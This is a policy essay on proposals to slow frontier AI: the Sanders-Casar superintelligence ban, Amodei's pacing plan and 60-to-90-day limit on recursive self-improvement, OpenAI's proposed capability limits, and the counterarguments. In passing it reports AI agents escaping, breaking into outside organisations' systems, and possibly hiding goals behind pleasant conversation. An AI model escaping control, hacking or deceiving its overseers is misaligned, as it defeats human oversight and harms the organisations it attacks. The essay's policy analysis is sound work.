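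The bill also prohibits systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and use inside the company counts as deployment. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

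The pause would apply to any AI system whose training takes 10^25 or more operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice that figure, so the threshold is roughly the one the 2023 open letter proposed. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, but the bill gives no date for this.

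After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifetimes and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Unlike Carson's auditors, who would report on what a company had done, the department could refuse permission before the company began.

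Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In their September summary, the sponsors also threatened companies with the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

Some employees of the companies want these rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, are among those who endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Scholz, speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" on the current path was an existential catastrophe. Neither man can stop his employer by resigning, so it makes sense that they would support a law. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence,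 praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". The bill had not become law by early December and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Would it outlaw AI that people already use?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, bases its main objection on the sponsors' own words. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill forbids models with either ability. If the sponsors have described current models correctly, their bill would make it a crime to develop or possess them.

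The evidence on research supports Reason's reading. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Lawyers could dispute whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but it is harder to argue that a system doing a quarter of the work has no capacity to automate it.

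Neither sponsor seems to have answered this objection directly. When he unveiled the bill, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That reassures people who use modest systems, but Reason's complaint is about the most capable ones. The sponsors could say that the bill is meant to stop those, but a criminal ban on possessing a current model goes further than a pause on building the next one. The word "possess" could cover a hospital or a small business that runs a capable open model on its own computers.

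A clause exempting models already on the market would remove most of the difficulty. But it would also leave in use the models that Casar says "cannot be properly controlled", which may make the exemption awkward for him.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they would have to worry about traits they had not intended. But if the law punished only intentional violations, a company could train whatever it liked and then claim it had not expected the result. The recklessness standard is therefore easier to defend than the list of traits, although the list's vagueness makes the standard more frightening.

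### A narrower ban

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but the term "recursive self-improvement" appears there only once, without a definition.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers a possible starting point for a definition by separating five things that people often confuse: handing a task to AI, automating that task, automating the whole process, making progress faster, and recursive self-improvement. He expects that people will still be needed for the work between tasks that nobody can specify in advance, and he thinks they must stay involved to keep control. They could lose that control if AI ran the whole cycle without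 them. Narayanan calls this closed loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or thresholds of computing power.

A ban on the closed loop would avoid most of Reason's objection because it would leave today's models legal, including those that do a large share of the research. It would also do little to slow companies in the meantime. A company could keep a person in the loop just to press "approve", so the drafters would have to specify how much human involvement is enough.

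### When the mistake is in the law

The main objection in principle is that a law is harder to undo than a promise, which makes it more reliable but also makes its mistakes last longer. If Congress sets a ceiling in the wrong place, both houses have to pass a correction and the president normally has to sign it. Until then, companies have to obey the faulty ceiling or risk prison.

The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. A needless two-year pause loses two years of benefits, but the work can then resume. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes roughly this distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He is open to a temporary pause that lasts for years, and he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and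 would bind only the United States.

One remedy is an expiry date. Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) proposes an AI testing programme that would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to a summary by the data company Quiver Quantitative. A bad rule would then end without a repeal, but a deadlocked Congress could let a good rule lapse just as easily.

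Legislators can also tie the end of a pause to an event. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI, so a deadlock in Congress would prolong the halt. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill also depends on the executive branch, because it lasts until the new department is fully staffed. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

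A review clause forces someone to reconsider a rule, though it doesn't end the rule by itself. Hawley's bill would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days to send Congress a plan for long-term oversight, with recommendations based on test results. Review is most useful when a rule depends on facts that change quickly. Anthropic's jump from 1 to 26 percent took only five months, so even an annual review is slow.

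Congress could instead write the rule's purpose into the statute and let an agency set the numbers. The agency could raise a threshold that had begun to catch harmless systems, or lower one that had begun to miss dangerous ones, without waiting for a vote. This is probably the best answer to the problem of speed, but it moves the decision from elected legislators to appointed officials, which weakens the argument from democratic authority. The rule would also share some of the weakness of a company's promise, because an administration that wanted to race could raise the threshold above anything the companies planned to build.

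## The case for voluntary steps that lead to law

Amodei treats voluntary restraint by companies and laws that bind them as stages of one process. A company voluntarily adopts a safety practice, shows that it can operate that way, and asks the government to require the practice of everyone else. On this view, persuading a chief executive to act also helps prepare for a law, so we can fairly judge a voluntary step partly by whether it makes a good law easier to write and pass.

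### Three steps

In the first step of the plan Amodei published in September 2026, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators with employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company could lie about stopping a training run, and its rivals have little reason to stop too unless somebody inside can confirm that it has. Anthropic took this step alone, and by the end of November it had let in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

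In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, so his plan depends on government well before it reaches a full statute.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while keeping their export controls against China. Amodei qualifies this step with "to the extent this is possible", and he has since welcomed White House efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An earlier Anthropic proposal for global coordination drew loosely on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Scientific American found it short on specifics.

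### Why now, and why not a pause

Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to study usefully, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to debate how society should use the technology.

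This is a good reason to slow down now, but it doesn't favour pacing over a pause, since researchers could study today's models just as well if nobody were training new ones. Amodei has other arguments against a pause. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. (If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.)

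The forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes nearly the opposite order. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer of a slowdown is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international agreement to slow down. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

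### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, dated 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would have five parts: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Most rules so far focus on models that companies sell. But Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen just as easily.

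Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would then test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, as well as its training or use inside the company. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

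The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices were good enough and worked as the company claimed.

Amodei considered two ways to pace AI development. The government could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer, since a company that improves its safeguards can go ahead. CyberScoop reports that he suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as the agency to decide. Lifland prefers capping computing power.

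Parekh thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, and calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay. He seems right, because an agency that can refuse a training run has much the same power as the new department in the Sanders and Casar bill. However, Amodei doesn't propose starting with a general pause or banning superintelligence.

### How the speed limit works

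Recursive self-improvement covers a range of activities. At one end, AI models write code that filters training data, which companies have allowed for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without humans intervening or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI". He thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it happen.

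He proposes a waiting period as the line between the two. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers can't use that model to help build its successor until 30 April, and they work with the previous model until then. The same wait applies to the successor, so the cycle can't speed up without limit. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

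The likely delay is modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. Research hardly slows because the company can still use its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, whose group built the model of AI progress, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

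These estimates are very uncertain, and they come from the same group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. But if they are roughly right, the speed limit's initial wait would add much less delay than the "year or two" that Amodei wanted. The agency would have to lengthen the wait greatly, or the pacing rules would have to provide most of the delay.

Someone also has to decide when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) set out a stricter version shortly before Amodei's essay. The developer would file a short digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor, so that the developer could not swap in a different model later. It could then use the model only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would be ten days at first and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to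 appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for instance to counter another model that was already causing damage.

The stricter version is probably easier to check. Amodei's rule bars a new model from capabilities research but allows other work, so an inspector would have to tell the two apart. A tool that makes training more reliable could serve both safety and capabilities.

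### What Anthropic is trying on itself

Anthropic has adopted its own version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) noted that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends that the law require, and suggested the gap reflects the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

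Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve its safeguards. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. Amodei describes the steps as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them.

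He argues that even six weeks is a serious setback when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But the benefit may be very small. Lifland's modelling suggests that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay would be longer, at about two weeks for the automation of AI research and four for white-collar work.

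Investors didn't seem to mind when Anthropic paused the release of its next AI model. Its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives other chief executives one less excuse for refusing a short delay.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop unilaterally, was nearly speechless at the offer of a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that only six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress ceased during each wait, six waits would delay that point by 84 days. He is angrier that Amodei recommends a longer wait but won't adopt it unless competitors do. He argues that a company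 on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei can reply that a company that gives up too much loses its influence over other companies. This is a stronger argument against stopping altogether than against waiting 60 days, which might still leave Anthropic near the frontier. A more persuasive defence of the 14 days is Lifland's remark that they let the company practise the technique.

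### State laws and lawsuits

If the first federal law overrode state laws, it could also become the strictest law companies ever faced. Amodei wants a federal bill to serve mainly as a minimum standard, so states could still pass stricter laws on most of the same subjects. He publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state regulation without a federal law to replace it. But his wording allows for exceptions, and a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, would have overridden some state laws.

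Amodei also thinks people should still be able to sue a company that failed to take reasonable care, even if it complied with a safety statute. He would apportion responsibility by fault, as ordinary negligence law does, rather than impose the strict liability that some advocates want for AI. Unlike David Sacks, he thinks liability alone can't ensure safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Dario Amodei about state laws and lawsuits. He would accept federal rules that override state ones on everyday matters such as deepfakes and content labels. For frontier AI, he would allow at most an override limited to the specific things the federal law covers.

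### OpenAI's offer

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure.

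Altman and Brockman wrote that if superintelligence would make humanity lose control of its future, they would prefer not to build it, and that every frontier lab should be ready to promise the same. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped. So at least one leading company has stopped some frontier work without waiting for its rivals, though only in response to its own failure.

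The proposal has large gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Parekh adds that it names no role for government. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

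That is a fair description of what the proposal requires today. The proposal matters more as a political offer, because OpenAI has now publicly accepted that capability should wait for safeguards. A legislator could put that principle into a bill, with a number and a penalty, and ask Altman to explain any opposition, though he could still object to the number.

### Publication, contract and law

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an academic version of the staged approach, describes three stages and is more explicit about what each should deliver. In the first, publication, a company records its important decisions, names the people who can stop a system, and publishes how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. A single company could start next week, without slowing down or revealing anything about its models' capabilities.

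On the second rung, the company signs a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop development and requires someone to sign off on each decision. A law then prevents the company from backing out of the arrangement. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic fall between the first two rungs. They see far more than the public would, but Anthropic hasn't said that they can halt a training run.

Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, began as an agreement among banks and later became binding by law. These cases show that large systems of control can grow from small voluntary steps, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because a list of mechanisms that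 lasted leaves out the voluntary rules that failed.

### How a voluntary step could help a law

A trial can answer the objection that a rule is impossible to follow. If Anthropic keeps its newest model out of capabilities research for two weeks at a time, other companies will find it harder to tell Congress that nobody can separate capabilities research from other work. They could still argue that keeping a model out for 90 days is very different from doing so for 14.

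Voluntary access also produces facts that legislators need. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, treats METR's November report on research automation inside Anthropic as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. He wants outside assessors to measure AI progress, research automation and the use of computing power, to provide the technical foundations for a pause. Disclosure by one company can prompt another to check its own records. After OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

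Complying with a law costs less when the equipment and people are already in place. A company that has built restricted computing clusters and trained staff to work with evaluators has already paid part of the cost of compliance, and the evaluators have learned what to ask for. Rivals that did neither would still face the full cost, as would a new company that reached the frontier later.

That difference gives the cautious company a commercial reason to want a law. Waiting 14 days puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that don't wait, and a statute would make them wait too. Constantin reports that OpenAI reasons the same way, arguing for shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind. But the company can also remove the disadvantage by ending its experiment, which is much quicker than passing a bill.

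### How it could get in the way

Voluntary steps might also make a law less likely. Legislators have many other problems to deal with, and a senator who dislikes regulation can cite evaluators at Anthropic and the White House's voluntary accord as proof that the industry is handling AI. Some observers also doubt the companies' motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that Anthropic's earlier proposal wasn't a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

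The companies' September promises don't seem to have ended interest in a law so far. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that month that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, and after the party won both houses in November, Senate Democrats were preparing comprehensive legislation. Nobody can know whether they would have moved faster if the companies had promised nothing.

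Companies that move first can also shape the law around what they already do. Karpf suspected this in September, when he asked whether the industry should police itself. Of Amodei's five principles, the one on embedded evaluators fits the suspicion best, since Anthropic had already met it. The speed limit fits less well, because Amodei is asking Congress for a wait at least four times as long as his company's own. But a company risks little by supporting a strict rule that it expects to fail.

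Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, which would stand even if every rival copied Anthropic and Congress then made its practices law. He thinks the standard Anthropic sets for its rivals is "woefully inadequate". Amodei assumes that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts without argument that they will do the same for future ones. If the assumption is wrong, Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence in exchange for safety practices that won't be good enough when they get there.

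Lifland also supports the first three principles and welcomes the speed limit, but thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement would probably have to follow even a strong American law.

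## The case against slowing AI by either route

President Trump rejected the executives' calls for a slower pace on 13 September 2026, the day after they made them. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he thought that beating China would itself help with the risks, according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 26 September, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fears about AI to several things he regards as hoaxes, including global warming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

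Trump's administration had already backed away from a much milder measure. In May it was preparing an executive order to set up voluntary testing of new models. David Sacks, who would later dare the companies to slow down on their own, reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing might turn into licensing in practice and delay new models. Sacks also believes regulation would make the country fall behind in a potentially existential race with China, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off the order, as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

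Some people who take the dangers seriously make a more careful case against slowing down. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. One of them, Nora Belrose, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Her objections to delay apply to both voluntary and legally required pauses, though her objections to enforcement apply mainly to the legal kind.

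### What a delay would cost

If treatments designed with AI would, hypothetically, save 100,000 lives a year, a pause that delayed them all by a year would lead to 100,000 more deaths. Nobody could identify the patients who died because of the delay, so they would have little political weight. Alexander sees a similar problem in American drug regulation, where he thinks unnecessary delays have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The approved medicines are mostly safe, but there are few of them.

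Sceptics also worry about growth. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, told Pacific leaders in November that AI was having a "material impact" on global growth and helping to offset an energy shock. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* warns that a "safety" mindset in Washington could endanger trillions of dollars of investment and tens of trillions in long-term gains.

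The loss from a temporary pause would probably be much smaller. It would delay most long-term gains without destroying them, and people could keep using existing models in the meantime. Investors would face a greater risk, because many have paid for data centres expecting models to keep improving.

The medical argument also depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk from AI. If a one-year pause lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives in expectation, 80 times the loss in the example. So the argument is persuasive mainly to people who think a pause would barely reduce the risk, or would increase it.

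A permanent ban is harder to defend. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but he thought a world that never got AI would more likely than not face catastrophe or severe decline within a century, perhaps through engineered diseases. These are guesses, and he still thought short, well-designed pauses could help. But anyone proposing to give up advanced AI for good has to consider how dangerous a future without it might be.

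These drawbacks count against both laws and voluntary pauses, in proportion to how much each slows AI development. If a single company paused, patients would lose little if its rivals delivered the same treatments, but the pause would also do little to reduce the risk.

### Whether safety researchers need the next model

Belrose thought that researchers learned to make AI safer by testing their ideas on real models. Before they had capable models to study, she argued, they had relied on theory, and some of their theories still misled the field. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have pushed them back towards theory. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that the early theorists had got some things right and even anticipated the direction of later research.

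Events since 2023 have strengthened her premise but weakened her conclusion. Amodei agrees with her about the models of 2023. Today's models, however, can work as agents and break into other companies' computers, so safety researchers would have plenty to study during a pause.

A sceptic can reply that the next generation of models will have faults that this one lacks. That is probably true, but it will be true of every generation, including the last one that people can control. Some people in the debate therefore favoured a "surgical" pause. It would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to work with, but that moment is hard to identify.

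Belrose was also encouraged by how well developers had taught chatbots to behave. Others replied that an AI might say pleasant things to the people who controlled it while having different goals. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a model's good behavior in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's agents had hidden goals.

### The jump when a pause ends

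AI improves partly through better methods and partly through cheaper, more plentiful computing power. A pause on training would do little to slow the production of chips, so unused hardware would accumulate, which researchers call a compute overhang. When the pause ended, companies could use all of this hardware at once to train models far more capable than the previous ones, and people would have had no chance to find the faults of the models in between.

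Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, a six-month pause would let a company buy about 15 percent more computing power for the same money. A two-year pause would give it about 75 percent more, and a ten-year pause 16 times as much. On this measure the objection is serious only for a long pause. But companies could also buy more chips during the pause. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), so even a six-month pause leaves time to build one.

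The people designing a pause can reduce the jump by raising the limit on training gradually, as Finke envisages, so that companies have to pass through the intermediate levels. They could also restrict hardware. Belrose noted that most proposals in 2023 did not restrict chips, but Sanders' bill of March 2026 would halt the construction of data centres.

Her argument also assumed that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. That assumption looks much weaker now that AI is speeding up AI research. If the alternative to a pause is a sudden acceleration, a pause followed by a gradual restart could make progress smoother.

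The risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends counts against both voluntary and legal pauses, but legislators can address it better by writing a gradual restart into the law. A company that has paused voluntarily and fallen behind its rivals will be tempted to restart with the largest training run it can afford.

### The power needed to enforce a lasting ban

Unlike a voluntary pause, a law has to be policed, and the policing may have to become more intrusive every year because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of this improvement range from three to 60 times a year, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. If nothing slowed the improvement, ten of the same chips would be enough after about six years at the lower rate, or about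 20 months at the higher one. A government that at first monitored a few giant data centres would eventually have to search offices and garages.

To avoid this, governments could restrict research that makes training more efficient. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work as one way to enforce these restrictions. He also thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases against countries that broke an international ban.

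In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, Belrose thought a successful worldwide ban would require some degree of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause could last indefinitely, and that governments would need increasingly draconian measures to sustain it.

Alexander called the fear of world dictatorship silly. He argued that treaties normally fail because countries don't sign or keep them, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops. He is probably right that a ban is more likely to collapse than to produce a tyranny. But he also observed that California has prevented most house building without a police state, which few people would have predicted a century ago. Rules can therefore last much longer than intended, even in an ordinary democracy.

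Not slowing down could concentrate power too. Quintin Pope, who also took part in the debate, thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI, because a ruler or a company could replace disobedient people with loyal machines. He opposed rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few supposedly safer companies. His argument counts against some kinds of regulation, but it also counts against letting one company or country win the race.

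Belrose also predicted that a legal pause would produce secret laboratories and drive the least cautious researchers abroad. A voluntary pause wouldn't make any laboratory illegal, but a researcher who disliked it could join a rival that was still training models.

### Whether China would carry on

Politicians most often object that Chinese companies would keep developing AI during a pause. Finke assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A seven-month American pause would erase that lead if Chinese companies kept up their usual speed. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts that AI needs some guardrails but says losing the country's edge over China "would be a national security threat".

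How bad it would be for the United States to lose its lead in AI depends partly on what the main danger is. The lead is valuable, and giving it up is reckless, if the danger is a hostile government with better AI. But if the danger is AI that nobody can control, having an American company build it first doesn't protect anyone. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, was thinking of uncontrollable AI when he said that a race with China "could be equally dangerous". When Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, he assumed that the winner would stay in control of it.

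Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*, a post from the AI Futures Project, that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of better American models, a technique called distillation, and can steal American methods or the models themselves. They would have less to copy if American models stopped improving.

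Suppose that without new American models to copy, Chinese companies could progress at only half their usual speed. They would then need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. Their slowdown would take time to appear, because they could keep learning from existing American models, and it would end once they caught up. On this assumption, the United States could slow down for longer than its lead suggests, but not indefinitely.

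The Trump administration has given this reply some support. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. If the accusation is correct, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, and the administration should be less afraid of a slowdown.

Chips are China's other weakness. According to Peter Barnett, most AI chips are in American data centres, so Chinese companies have to share the rest with every other country unless they can use chips remotely.

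In November the United States tightened its restrictions on remote access. According to experts cited by Castillo and Kurtenbach, the change closed a significant loophole that had allowed access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Export controls have disappointed their supporters before. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. But training a frontier model takes many thousands of powerful chips, so SMIC's success with phone chips is weak evidence that China can do without Nvidia.

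This evidence makes a short American slowdown look less dangerous than Trump suggests, provided the chip controls hold. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new controls to strain US-China relations. The controls that make it safer for the United States to slow down alone may therefore make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

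The objection that a pause would help China catch up applies differently to the two routes. If one American company pauses, the others can preserve the national lead, so China gains little. A federal law would stop them all and put the lead at risk, but a government can restrict chip exports, protect companies from espionage and negotiate with Beijing. A group of companies that paused together would put the same lead at risk and have none of those powers.

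### What an international limit would require

A treaty that also stopped Chinese companies would answer the objection, if each government could check that the other was keeping it. Peter Barnett describes one built around a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which nobody could train a model. Governments would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, where equipment would check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Officials would track new chips from the factory to make sure they went only to monitored sites, and each country would let foreign inspectors verify all this. People could keep using existing AI models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

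A treaty would have to prevent dangerous models from being built, because nobody could reliably contain them afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The leading models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

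Amir doubts that any such agreement would work. Each country would have to slow down while suspecting that its rival had not, and he argues that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." Peter Barnett proposes inspecting the chips and buildings, which are much harder to hide than software. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, and large data centres can be detected from satellite images and electricity use. If the monitoring equipment proved unreliable, countries could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off, though they would then lose the use of their existing AI. His proposal is a good one while dangerous models need huge data centres, but not once a small, hidden group of chips is enough.

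Military sites would be especially hard to inspect, because governments rarely let rivals inside them. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mutual distrust, because both feared nuclear war. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but neither he nor Trump seems frightened enough of AI to accept similar inspections.

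The countries would also have to agree on how the limit would end. Finke examined eight treaties or sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive before AI is safe. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the time preparing. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might resent having to obey it.

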